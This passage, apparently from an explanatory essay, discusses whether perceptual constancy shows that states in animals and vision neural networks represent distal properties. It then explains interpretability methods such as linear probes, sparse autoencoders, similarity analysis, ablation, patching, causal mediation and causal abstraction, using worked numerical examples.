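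Incomplete constancy is compatible with Burge's account, since a state can represent a property and be slightly wrong about it, and his account requires states that can be wrong. But incomplete constancy does weaken the inference from what a state tracks to what it represents. If a feature's value always falls between the real size and the projected size, we could say that it represents real size with a systematic error, or that it correctly represents a mixture of the two. We can't tell from the pattern of responses alone which description is right.

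Olin (2016), in *Burge on Perception and Sensation*, argues more generally that Burge has not established the distinction between perception and mere sensation, partly because some constancies may rest on properties of the stimulation that don't change. For example, Foster and Nascimento showed that the ratios between colour receptors' responses to different surfaces could in principle support colour constancy, at least for relations between colours. If these ratios are present at the retina, surface stimulation seems to explain more of the constancy than step 1 allows.

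Coliva finds Burge's distinction illuminating but suspects that scientists don't draw it themselves. Burge admits that they often call a state a representation when he thinks it lacks accuracy conditions. Coliva also questions his treatment of smell. Salmon seem to follow the same scent back to the river as it gets stronger, which looks like treating a smell as the same across changes in stimulation.

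### The object, the light or the pixels

Even if a state has accuracy conditions, something has to determine what it is about. When a white mug gives the robot's feature a value of 5, the value depends on the mug's surface, the light that leaves the mug, the pixel values and the activations of earlier layers. In philosophy, the distality problem is the question of which link in this causal chain the state represents.

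In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske used constancy to answer this question. The robot's feature has a value of 5 for the white mug in both sun and shade, so someone who knew only this value could conclude that the mug was white, but couldn't tell whether its pixel value was 200 or 40. The feature's value therefore carries information about the mug but not about the pixel value that led to it.

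Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012), which Adams and Maher quote, applies the same idea to frogs. Researchers once thought that the frog's feeding response depended almost entirely on cells in its retina that respond to small dark moving spots. But an object one centimetre wide and 10 centimetres away makes a spot of the same size as an object five centimetres wide and 50 centimetres away, and later experiments showed that frogs usually respond to the size of the object, not the spot. Schulte takes this as a reason to say that frogs represent the sizes of objects. Adams and Maher object that constancy mechanisms respond to real size only some of the time, since the size of the retinal image sometimes affects them too.

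There is a more general difficulty, a version of the disjunction problem described earlier. Constancy rules out any single pixel pattern as the content of the state, but it doesn't rule out a disjunction, such as "200 for the mug and 50 for the table, or 40 for the mug and 10 for the table, or ...". For every value *v* of a feature *h*, there is a set of images

*P*ᵥ = all images *x* for which *h*(*x*) = *v*

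In a deterministic network with fixed weights, the feature has the value *v* exactly when the image belongs to *P*ᵥ. Having this value therefore correlates perfectly with membership of *P*ᵥ, but at best very well with whiteness. If the state represented whatever it correlated with most closely, it would represent membership of *P*ᵥ and would never be wrong.

The images in the set may even have something simple in common. If the network divides the mug's pixel value by the table's, they all share a single ratio. The same value could then be wrong as a measure of whiteness but right as a measure of the ratio, as with the paper on the paler surround.

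Dretske later tried to solve this in *Misrepresentation* (1986) by appealing to learning. An animal that can learn new signs of the same thing has no fixed list of stimuli that produce the state, because it may always learn another. The thing itself is then the only stable candidate for what the state indicates. This argument is little help with an ordinary trained network, because its weights no longer change, so the set *P*ᵥ is fixed. It might apply to a network that goes on learning, although we could still describe the disjunction for each moment.

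In his interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge bases his answer on how biologists explain what animals do. They describe how animals eat, mate and navigate in terms of the physical things around them before attributing any representations. Perceptions are therefore likely to be about such things rather than patterns of stimulation, which play no comparable role in an animal's life. For a perception to be about a particular property, the animal must also be able to discriminate that property using its constancies.

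This kind of answer works for the mug-sorting robot, because whether it puts a mug on the right shelf depends on the mug's colour, not on a ratio between pixel values. But that standard of correctness comes from the robot's task. Constancy narrows down what a state could represent, and something else, such as the system's task or history, has to select among the remaining candidates.

### Constancy without representation

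Gibson, the psychologist who denied that vision needs internal representations, also thought that the stimulus contains enough information to determine the scene. He thought it seems too poor only to someone who starts from a single frozen image on the retina. As an animal moves, some patterns in the light around it stay the same, and these depend on the layout of the surroundings. Gibson called these patterns invariants and held that animals can pick them up directly.

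The horizon provides an example. Suppose a person whose eyes are 1.6 metres above flat ground looks at a post 2.4 metres tall. In an image like the camera's above, with the person's eye height written as *h*,

distance in the image from the base of the post to the horizon = *f* × *h* / *d*

height of the post in the image = *f* × *H* / *d*

and dividing the post's height by the distance to the horizon leaves *H*/*h*, or 1.5. The post's image is half as high at eight metres as at four, but the ratio is the same at both distances. A perceiver who responds to the ratio has a form of size constancy without first working out how far away the post is.

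The ratio gives the right height only if the post stands on the same level ground as the viewer, rather than on a platform, for example. Gibson's followers can reply that the ground is usually continuous where an animal lives, and that the animal needn't represent this fact to benefit from it. Burge could agree that the animal needn't represent it, since he too denies that the visual system represents its formation principles. They still disagree about whether the resulting state has accuracy conditions.

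In *How Direct Is Visual Perception?* (1981), Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that Gibson's appeal to picking up invariants explains nothing unless he limits what can count as one. Otherwise, we could explain how someone recognises a shoe by saying that they pick up whatever invariant all shoes have. They also argued that detecting a property of the light isn't the same as perceiving the surroundings, even if the two always go together. If the ratio in the light is correlated with the post, each carries information about the other, so on their view the correlation alone can't explain why the person sees the post and not the light. They explain this as an inference from a representation of the light to a representation of the surroundings.

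Their criticism shows that invariants don't solve the distality problem, but not that inference, their own solution, is the only one. A state could be about the post because of how the person uses the state, for example to decide whether to climb over the post, even if no earlier state represents the light.

Orlandi's *The Innocent Eye* (2014) takes a position between these two. Orlandi accepts that vision ends in representations, but denies that it reaches them by inference or through representations at every stage. On this view, regularities in the environment shape how the visual system is wired, and the wiring then leads from stimulation to a suitable percept. Artificial neural networks are a useful model of this process. Training adjusts a network's connections to regularities in its images, and the units between input and output may simply pass on effects, as falling dominoes do. Nothing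 in the network needs to represent the assumption that light comes from above, even if someone describes a unit as "assuming" it.

This is plausible for the weights and many early activations. Burge makes a similar distinction in *Reply to Block* (2014), where he says that the inputs to perceptual systems and the very early results of processing them correlate with the environment but have no accuracy conditions of their own. On his view, the edge filter described earlier, whose response changed with the light, would be non-representational.

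It's less clear that every intermediate state merely causes the next one. Springle reports that Rescorla defends Burge by appealing to the success of Bayesian models of perception. In these models, a perceptual system weighs hypotheses about the scene by combining how probable each was beforehand with how well it fits the stimulation. If the models describe real stages of processing, some intermediate states stand for hypotheses about the scene. An opponent can answer that a system may behave as a Bayesian model predicts without going through the stages the model describes.

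The disagreement is easier to resolve for a particular state than for vision as a whole. Suppose a network has a mid-level value for the direction of the light, and separate later processes use it to judge the shape of a bump, the colour of a wall and the position of a lamp. If a misleading image makes this value wrong, all three judgements should be wrong in ways that fit the same mistaken direction. It would then be hard to explain the errors without mentioning what the value stands for. If the value instead affects only one output and has no consistent relation to the light, Orlandi's description is better.

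### The argument applied to a neural network

Burge's argument needs several changes before it applies to a vision model:

| Step in the argument | An animal | An image classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input underdetermines the scene | Yes, though movement and a second eye help | Yes, especially for a single photograph from an unknown camera |
| Some states respond to the same distal property across changes in the input | Often, but imperfectly | Varies between networks and has to be measured |
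| Explanations of those states need accuracy conditions | Yes, according to Burge, who relies on perceptual psychology | Needs a separate argument |
| Something determines which property the states should match | The animal's activities, its learning and its evolution | The training data and objective, and perhaps what people use the network for |

The step about explanation changes because Burge supports it with the sciences of perception. In *Perception*, Burge (2022) still bases his account of what he calls the most primitive type of representational mind on those sciences. They study animals, so their success doesn't show that we need accuracy conditions to explain a network. Researchers can also calculate every activation exactly from the pixels and the weights, although, as with the mug-sorting robot, that wouldn't identify what the network's mistakes have in common.

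Burge also sets conditions that an image classifier doesn't seem to meet. Ganson and colleagues list what he requires of any sensory state, including those that fall short of perception. The state must belong to a capacity of something capable of behaviour, and present stimulation must control the state. The capacity must serve a biological function by discriminating between stimuli of a particular kind. A classifier's activations depend on the present image and discriminate between images, but the classifier has no biological functions, and producing a label barely counts as behaviour, if it counts at all. Taken literally, these conditions imply that a classifier has no sensory states, so it has none that constancy could turn into perceptions. A robot that moves around and picks things up comes closer to meeting the conditions, but it still lacks a biological function.

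Representation may not require biology. Burge insists that accuracy is different from contributing to survival. In his theory, the main role of an animal's needs and activities is to help determine what its perceptions are about, and a network's training might partly fill that role. In the interview, Burge says that causal relations to the environment help to make perceptual states what they are, through the individual's learning or the evolution of its species. A network trained on photographs of mugs has an indirect causal relation to real mugs, through the cameras that photographed them and the people who labelled the pictures.

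If history matters in this way, two identical networks could differ in what they represent. A random number generator could happen to produce the same weights as a trained network. The two networks would respond identically to every image and have the same constancies, but only the trained one would have a history that connects its features with mugs. On a view like Burge's, the random network's features might not represent whiteness, at least until someone put the network to use. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has a reason to think that content depends on present use instead of history.

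Training has the same weakness that Burge sees in evolution. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals reproduce, accurate or not, and training would keep a feature that tracked whiteness inaccurately if this led to better labels. But when engineers train a network to estimate the distance to each point in an image and compare its outputs with laser measurements, the objective rewards accuracy about a distal property. Natural selection never rewards accuracy so directly. Even then, the objective applies directly to the network's final output and only indirectly to its intermediate features.

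Adams and Maher would reply that the accuracy standard belongs to the engineers. Errors do lead to changes in the weights during training, but it's debatable whether the training procedure is part of the system or something people do to it. After training, an ordinary classifier can't adjust its weights in response to a mistake, so by their criterion it is like the window that someone else has to shut.

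A more modest version of the argument avoids most of these disputes because it does not claim that a network's states have accuracy conditions in their own right. Suppose a feature tracks whiteness as the lighting changes, the network's task sets a standard of correctness, and errors in the feature explain errors on the task. Then we have good grounds to say that the feature represents whiteness relative to that task, regardless of who set the task. This conclusion is weaker than Burge's conclusion about animals, and constancy is only one of the three premises it needs.

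## What can be read out of a network's internal states

The modest version of the argument starts from a feature that tracks whiteness as the light changes. A trained network's features aren't labeled, so researchers have to search for such a feature among thousands of activations, most commonly with a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare the probe to a thermometer because it takes a reading at one layer without changing the network.

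### How a linear probe works

To probe a layer for whiteness, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Photograph many white and grey mugs, and set aside every picture of some of the mugs for the final test.
2. Run the other pictures through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the layer's activations for each picture as a vector *h*.
3. Adjust the probe's own weights until its answers match the known colours as closely as possible.
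4. Run the test pictures through the network and count how often the probe's answer is right.

Alain and Bengio's probe has the formula

probabilities = softmax(*W* *h* + *b*)

where *W* contains one row of weights for each possible answer, *b* contains one constant for each answer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. With only two answers, this reduces to

probability of "white" = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

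In the earlier two-unit layer, the white mug had activations of 11 and −2 in the sun. A probe with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a constant of −3 gives it a score of 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × (−2) − 3 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. In the shade, its activations were 7 and 1, which also give a score of 2. For a quantity such as an angle, researchers fit a linear regression instead and report *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

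Probes must be tested on new pictures because a probe with as many weights as the number of pictures it was fitted to can usually fit any labels. Some early layers have millions of activations, so Alain and Bengio fitted their probes to a random subset of the activations, or to their averages over positions in the image.

Alain and Bengio applied the method to ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet categories. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 percent of the pictures. A probe after the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers misclassified 94 percent, and one after the last block misclassified 31 percent. The layers had converted information already in the pixels into a format that a probe could use more easily. Alain and Bengio compare this to the difference between a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's code. The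 printout contains at least as much information, but a person couldn't recognize the lion from it quickly enough to escape.

Researchers treat linear decoding as a sign that information is in a format the network can use, because the next layer also starts by computing weighted sums. If a linear probe can extract whiteness, a single unit in the next layer could in principle do so too. Baker and colleagues point out that for brains this standard may be too strict, since single neurons can perform nonlinear operations, or too lenient, since each neuron connects to only a few others. It can also be too lenient for convolutional networks, because a probe can draw on the whole layer while a unit in the next layer draws on only a small neighbourhood of it.

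### What else could produce a high score

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the network. Researchers use several controls to rule these out:

| Control | What the researcher does | False conclusion it can rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | Fits the same kind of probe to the image itself | The network's processing made the property easy to decode |
| Untrained network | Fits the probe to the same architecture with random weights | The network learned to encode the property |
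| Shuffled labels | Refits the probe after assigning the answers to pictures at random | The score reflects the property, when it is within the range of luck |
| Control task | Gives each object a random label and keeps it the same in every picture | The activations made the property explicit, when the probe memorised the objects |
| No image | Removes the picture from a vision-language model's input | The decoded information came from the picture |

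Probes can be surprisingly accurate even on untrained networks. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the error of their probes fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across layers with random weights. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) decoded a simple property of the input from an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy. An accuracy of 98 percent on the trained network would therefore not be evidence that training made the property decodable.

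*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 vision encoders and refitted every probe 1,000 times with shuffled answers. A real score counted as notable if it exceeded 95 percent of the shuffled ones. About one useless probe in twenty would pass this test by luck, so testing many encoders and tasks is likely to produce some false positives. Failing the test doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the main probes used features averaged over the image, and averaging can hide information about a small object.

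Control tasks come from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, while a more complex probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The complex probe was far better at memorising, so its accuracy on the real task was weaker evidence of what the activations represent.

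*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task doesn't resemble any natural task. The control task gives "love" the same label whether the word is a noun or a verb, and the best strategy for it is pure memorisation. In the mug experiment, testing only on mugs left out of training already serves much of the same purpose as a control task, because memorising the old mugs doesn't help with new ones.

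The control without an image matters because a vision-language model can often guess the answer from the question alone. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work by Liao and colleagues showing that, without this control, probes can make a model's answers seem to depend on the image more than they do.

### Fitting in the sun and testing in the shade

None of these controls tests for constancy. Testing for it requires fitting a probe under one light or viewpoint and testing the probe under another. In the following invented example, a researcher fits one probe to photographs of mugs in the sun and another to photographs of mugs in the shade. Half the mugs are white and half are grey, so guessing the colour would score 50 percent.

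| | Tested in the sun | Tested in the shade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted in the sun | 95% | 50% |
| Fitted in the shade | 50% | 95% |

If the researcher had tested each probe only under the light it was trained on, they would have reported that whiteness can be decoded with 95 percent accuracy in both lights. This would be true, but the rule for decoding whiteness changes with the light, so neither probe has found a feature that stays the same in both.

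The layer might just contain a unit that tracks brightness. Suppose it averages 20 for white mugs and 10 for grey ones in the sun, and 4 and 2 in the shade, where the light is a fifth as strong. The sun probe classifies a mug as white if the unit's value is above 15, so it classifies every mug in the shade as grey. The shade probe uses a cut-off of 3, so it classifies nearly every mug in the sun as white. If the values vary around their averages just enough to produce the 5 percent error rate in each light, no single cut-off classifies more than about 73 percent of all the mugs correctly.

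But the same table could come from a layer that does contain a stable feature. Suppose that in the sun, unit 1 averages 1.64 for white mugs and −1.64 for grey ones, with a standard deviation of 1, while unit 2 varies just as much but is unrelated to colour. In the shade, the two units swap roles. The sun probe gives all its weight to unit 1, so it does no better than chance in the shade. A probe that adds the two units gets about 88 percent right in both lights, because the sum always averages 1.64 for white mugs and −1.64 for grey ones. The sun probe missed this direction because unit 2 carried no information about colour in the sunny pictures.

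It is therefore better to fit one probe to pictures taken under several lights and test it on pictures taken under a different light. The researcher should also compare the probe's numerical values, not just its answers, since the cut-off that turns values into answers can hide a value that drifts with the light. Even a clear failure would apply only to the layer probed, since a later layer could still correct for the light.

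### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe can find only the properties that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any one picture. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe the two steps as

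*z* = σ(*W*₁(*x* − *b*))

rebuilt *x* = *W*₂ *z* + *b*

where *x* is the layer's vector of activations and *z* is the longer list. The function σ keeps *z* sparse, for example by setting all but the 32 largest entries to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt vector as close to *x* as possible, and some versions add a penalty for using too many entries. If a layer packs five features into two units, as in the pentagon example, *z* would ideally have five entries, and only two of them would be active for a picture with two of the features.

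An autoencoder often splits one concept across several entries. For example, Klotz and colleagues note that a bird's striped belly might activate one entry for stripes and another for bellies. How finely it splits concepts depends partly on how many entries the researchers allow. Williams and colleagues doubt that splitting is always a defect, because a network may not have a single correct decomposition, and the best one may depend on what researchers want to explain. But splitting is a practical problem for constancy. An autoencoder might produce one entry for white things in the sun and another for white things in the shade, and neither would be constant even if the two together were.

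Researchers still have to work out what each feature responds to, and one way to do this is feature visualisation. A computer starts with an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the feature's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats this many times. The resulting image activates the feature strongly, but it doesn't show what else would. For example, a brightness feature and a whiteness feature might both produce a bright white patch.

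For this reason, researchers usually show people real photographs as well. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and tested whether people could understand the features. For each feature, people saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs that activated the feature strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described it in their own words. The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

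One study avoided an older test in which people choose which of two new images activates a feature. When the researchers ran that test on ResNet-50 with example images that carried almost no information about the feature, participants still chose correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Participants could apparently succeed by ruling out the wrong image.

In the results below, a clicking score of 50 means the spots people clicked were no better than the average spot in the image. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of a feature, as measured by a language model. People rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

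| Model | Training | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located and described its features least consistently. A researcher's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore poor evidence that its label is right. The scores did not correlate significantly with how well the models classified or segmented images, but a comparison of only six models could miss any correlation that isn't very strong.

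Even if everyone agrees that a feature means "stripes", it might respond to something that usually accompanies stripes in photographs. Klotz and colleagues tested for this by changing one thing at a time. They matched autoencoder features from CLIP and DINOv2 with human annotations of bird photographs. Then they used an image editor to change a single attribute, such as a breast pattern from solid to spotted, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. Their score is

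score = change in how often the "added" features are active − change in how often the "removed" features are active

If the features matched with "spotted" went from active in 10 percent of the pictures to 60 percent, and those matched with "solid" went from 70 to 30 percent, the score would be 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. (These figures are invented.)

Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero, as they should, but one established measure gave an untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones. In one type of autoencoder, longer lists of features matched the annotations better up to a point, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A good match with human labels therefore didn't guarantee that a feature responded to the labelled attribute. The features also matched the annotations much less closely than linear probes did, so the autoencoders had isolated only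 part of the available information.

The same design would work for the mugs. A whiteness feature should change when the editor repaints the mug but not when the editor dims the light.

### Comparing whole layers

Representational similarity analysis compares the overall arrangement of a layer's responses instead of looking for one feature. Researchers show a network a set of pictures and calculate the distance between the layer's activation vectors for every pair of pictures. They can do the same with another network or with brain recordings, then correlate the two sets of distances. The method can therefore compare systems whose units don't correspond one to one.

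Applying the method to the two-unit layer shows how a stable feature can be overlooked. The white mug has a whiteness of 5, and the dark grey mug, which reflects a fifth as much light, has a whiteness of 1. The light has a strength of 10 in the sun and 5 in the shade.

| Pair of pictures | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| White mug in sun, white mug in shade | 5 |
| White mug in sun, grey mug in sun | 4 |
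| White mug in sun, grey mug in shade | 6.4 |

The layer's activations for the white mug in the sun are closer to those for a different mug in the sun than to those for the same mug in the shade. Judging by these distances, the layer seems to be organised mainly by lighting. Across the four possible pictures, lighting accounts for 61 percent of the variance in the activations and whiteness for 39 percent. But the whiteness direction is the same in both lighting conditions, and a probe could find it.

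This can happen in trained networks too. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The networks had to output an easy property, the value of one particular entry, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. They learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (2025), by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, reports that the easy property nevertheless explained over 50 percent of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5 percent.

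In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, similarity analysis was misleading about what networks could do. Networks trained to compute both an easy property and a hard one looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy property, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property didn't look especially similar to each other either. This is partly because networks learn easy properties first, and partly because there are more ways to compute a hard one. When the researchers changed the activations of a network trained on both properties along the direction for either one, they could flip the network's answer about that property without affecting its answer about the other, so the network was using both.

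They also trained networks to report the colour, shape and texture of objects in artificial images. Every network learned colour most easily. Colour also dominated the activations of plain convolutional networks, but shape dominated those of ResNets, which have connections that skip layers. So even for visual properties, the share of a layer's activity that a property explains is a poor guide to how much the network's answers depend on that property. If whiteness is harder to compute than brightness, a network could depend on a whiteness feature that these methods barely detect.

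### Decodable but unused

The opposite can happen as well. A property may be easy to decode from a layer but have no effect on anything that comes later. Suppose the two-unit layer feeds a single unit, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6. Raising the mug's whiteness by one raises the two activations by 0.6 and 0.8, which changes the next unit's input by

0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

A probe could recover the mug's whiteness exactly, but the rest of the network would respond the same way to a white mug and a grey one.

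Networks can easily end up carrying such information. Many add each layer's output to its input, so traces of the image persist unless something cancels them, and ordinary training puts little pressure on networks to remove traces that do no harm. The untrained network with 98 percent decodability is an extreme case, since it had not learned to use the property at all.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that information decodable from a vision transformer's internal states does not always affect its output. In transformers that count objects, probes could accurately decode the number of objects from the final-layer vectors of the patches that contained them. But replacing these vectors with ones from another image no longer changed the network's answer, probably because the network had already passed the count to the vector from which it computes its answer.

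Researchers have found similar gaps outside vision. In the small language-like models of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could decode how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that matter most to a probe with those that most affect a model's output. Some features were in both groups, but many that mattered most to the probe had little influence on the model's behaviour.

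Vision-language models sometimes give wrong answers about properties that a probe can decode from their internal states. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), probes on the vision encoders, and on the projectors after them, recovered enough information to solve simple tasks that the complete models often got wrong, such as judging whether two circles overlap. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for the slant of textured surfaces. In such cases the probe shows that the encoder supplies the information, but this does not justify concluding that the model as a whole perceives the property, even in the functional sense.

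A layer can affect a network's answer even when probes score poorly on it. In the middle layers of the counting transformers, probes recovered little about the number of objects, but replacing the vectors of the object patches there changed the network's answer. The researchers add that this shows only that the vectors matter, not whether they carry the count itself or an intermediate result that later layers need to compute it.

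## Whether the network uses what it carries

To test whether a network uses a feature that a probe can read, researchers change the feature's value while the network processes a picture and check whether the output changes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

For the picture of the white mug in the sun, the two-unit layer described earlier has activations of 11 and −2, which correspond to a whiteness of 5 and a light of 10. In each of the three main methods, the network processes the picture up to this layer, the researcher changes the activations, and the remaining layers compute an answer from the changed values.

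Ablation removes a feature. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, writes the operation as

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*) *ŵ*

where *h* is the vector of activations and *ŵ* is the feature's direction, scaled to a length of one. For the mug, this changes the activations to 8 and −6, so the whiteness is 0 and the light is still 10. But zero isn't a neutral value. On this scale it is the whiteness of a perfectly black mug, so a network that uses the feature might answer "black" instead of losing track of the colour. Setting the feature to its average avoids this. If half the mugs are white (5) and half are dark grey (1), the average whiteness is 3, and the activations become 9.8 and −3.6.

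Activation patching copies a value from another picture. The dark grey mug in the sun has a whiteness of 1, and copying that value into the white mug's vector gives activations of 8.6 and −5.2. Researchers can also copy the activations of a whole layer, or only those at certain places in the image. For example, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes copying the vision encoder's activations at the positions of dots in one image into the processing of another.

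Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to the activations and doesn't require a second picture. Adding 3 units of whiteness changes the activations to 12.8 and 0.4 and raises the whiteness to 8, a value no mug in the example has.

| | What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What a changed answer shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | Sets the feature to zero or to its average | The picture, the weights and the rest of the layer | The answer depended on something in the removed component |
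| Patching | Gives the feature its value from another picture | The picture, the weights and the rest of the layer | The two pictures' difference in this feature is enough to change the answer |
| Steering | Adds a chosen amount to the feature | The picture, the weights and the rest of the layer | The feature can control the answer, though perhaps only at values that never occur naturally |

The answer in the last column has to be the network's own, not a probe's. Sanghavi studied a vision transformer trained only to label photographs, and fitted linear probes to estimate how far each patch of an indoor scene was from the camera. At layer 8 of 12, the probe's average error was about 0.88 metres. Removing the probe's direction raised the probe's error by 83 percent at that layer, and by 49 to 165 percent across all layers. Removing a random direction usually made almost no difference.

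These figures are weak evidence about whether the network uses depth. The ablation makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every patch, so the probe predicts the same depth for the whole room, and its error was almost bound to rise. The comparison with random directions doesn't help much, because in 768 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the probe's, so removing it should barely change the probe's output. Sanghavi concedes that the experiment shows only that the probe depends on the direction, and that a full causal claim would require measuring the effect on the network's labels.

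### Splitting an effect between two routes

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a particular internal state. For example, suppose two pictures contain a patch with identical, slightly pink pixels. In the first, the surround suggests pink light, so the patch is probably a grey surface. In the second, the surround suggests white light, so the patch is probably pink. A model's score for "grey" minus its score for "pink" is 4 in the first picture and −2 in the second. A researcher suspects that one of the model's internal states carries the colour of the light, and wants to know how much of the change in score passes through it.

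Write *x*\* for the pink-lit surround and *x* for the white-lit one. *Z*(*x*) is the value the state takes when the surround is *x*, and *Y*(*x*, *z*) is the score when the surround is *x* and the researcher sets the state to *z*. Then

total effect = *Y*(*x*, *Z*(*x*)) − *Y*(*x*\*, *Z*(*x*\*))

natural direct effect = *Y*(*x*, *Z*(*x*\*)) − *Y*(*x*\*, *Z*(*x*\*))

natural indirect effect = *Y*(*x*\*, *Z*(*x*)) − *Y*(*x*\*, *Z*(*x*\*))

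The direct effect comes from changing the surround while the state keeps its old value. The indirect effect comes from keeping the surround and giving the state the value it would have had with the new one. The researcher therefore needs four runs of the model (the scores are invented):

| Surround in the picture | Value of the state | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pink-lit | From the pink-lit picture | 4 |
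| White-lit | From the white-lit picture | −2 |
| Pink-lit | From the white-lit picture | −0.5 |
| White-lit | From the pink-lit picture | 2.5 |

The total effect is −2 − 4 = −6. The indirect effect is −0.5 − 4 = −4.5, and the direct effect is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. Three quarters of the change passes through the state, and changing the state alone turns the answer from "grey" to "pink". The rest bypasses the state, perhaps through units that compare the patch with its surround without estimating the light.

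Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but they don't have to. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect, because that effect is measured with aspirin held at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the total effect of the drug is that the patient recovers.

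The same can happen in a network whenever the effect of the state depends on the rest of the picture. If the score for the white-lit picture had been −5 instead of −2, the total effect would have been −9, while the other two effects would still have been −4.5 and −1.5. The remaining −3 arises only when both things change together. An identity that always holds uses the direct effect of the reverse change, from the white-lit surround back to the pink-lit one:

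total effect = indirect effect − direct effect of the reverse change

In the altered example, the reverse direct effect is −0.5 − (−5) = 4.5. Subtracting it from the indirect effect gives the total effect, −4.5 − 4.5 = −9. In a linear system, reversing the change only reverses the sign of the direct effect, so the ordinary direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

These quantities are hard to measure in medicine because doctors can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but researchers can run a network on the same input as often as they like. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, did this with language models such as GPT-2. They replaced "nurse" with "man" in sentences like "The nurse said that", which raised the probability of "he" relative to "she", and measured how much of this change passed through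 individual units. Most of it passed through relatively few of the model's components. The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised the team because the network isn't linear.

A large indirect effect is evidence of causal mediation, but it doesn't show what the mediating state represents. In a network without skip connections, for example, the indirect effect through a whole layer equals the total effect, whatever the layer's activations represent. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) classifies interpretability research by the kind of mediator it uses, and recommends searching for better mediators than those in current use, which are mostly linear.

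### What it takes to implement a variable

To find out whether the state stands for the colour of the light, a researcher can compare the network with a simple algorithm. Let pinkness be a number that is positive for pink, negative for green and zero for neutral grey, and assume that the surround is a neutral surface. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Light = pinkness of the surround in the image.
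2. Surface colour = pinkness of the patch in the image − light.
3. Answer "pink" if the surface colour is above 1, "green" if it is below −1, and "grey" otherwise.

The network implements this algorithm's light variable if changing some internal state always has the same effect on the network's answer as changing the light has on the algorithm's. This is the basic idea of causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2021. The usual test is an interchange intervention. The network processes a base picture, but with the state it had for a source picture. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes this as

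new answer = *f*(*x*; *h* ← *h*(*x*′))

where *f* is the model, *x* is the base picture, *x*′ is the source picture and *h* is the state. As *Inference Dynamics* (2026) explains, activation patching is nearly the same operation, but researchers can use it without a complete algorithm in mind. The algorithm adds a prediction for every pair of pictures.

Well-chosen pairs can separate hypotheses that ordinary patching would confuse. In the base picture, let the patch and the light both have a pinkness of 3. In the source picture, let both have a pinkness of 5. The correct answer is "grey" for each, since 3 − 3 and 5 − 5 are both zero. The state could carry any of three things:

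| What the state carries | Calculation after the swap | Predicted answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour of the light | 3 − 5 = −2 | Green |
| Colour of the surface | 0 | Grey |
| Colour of the patch in the image | 5 − 3 = 2 | Pink |

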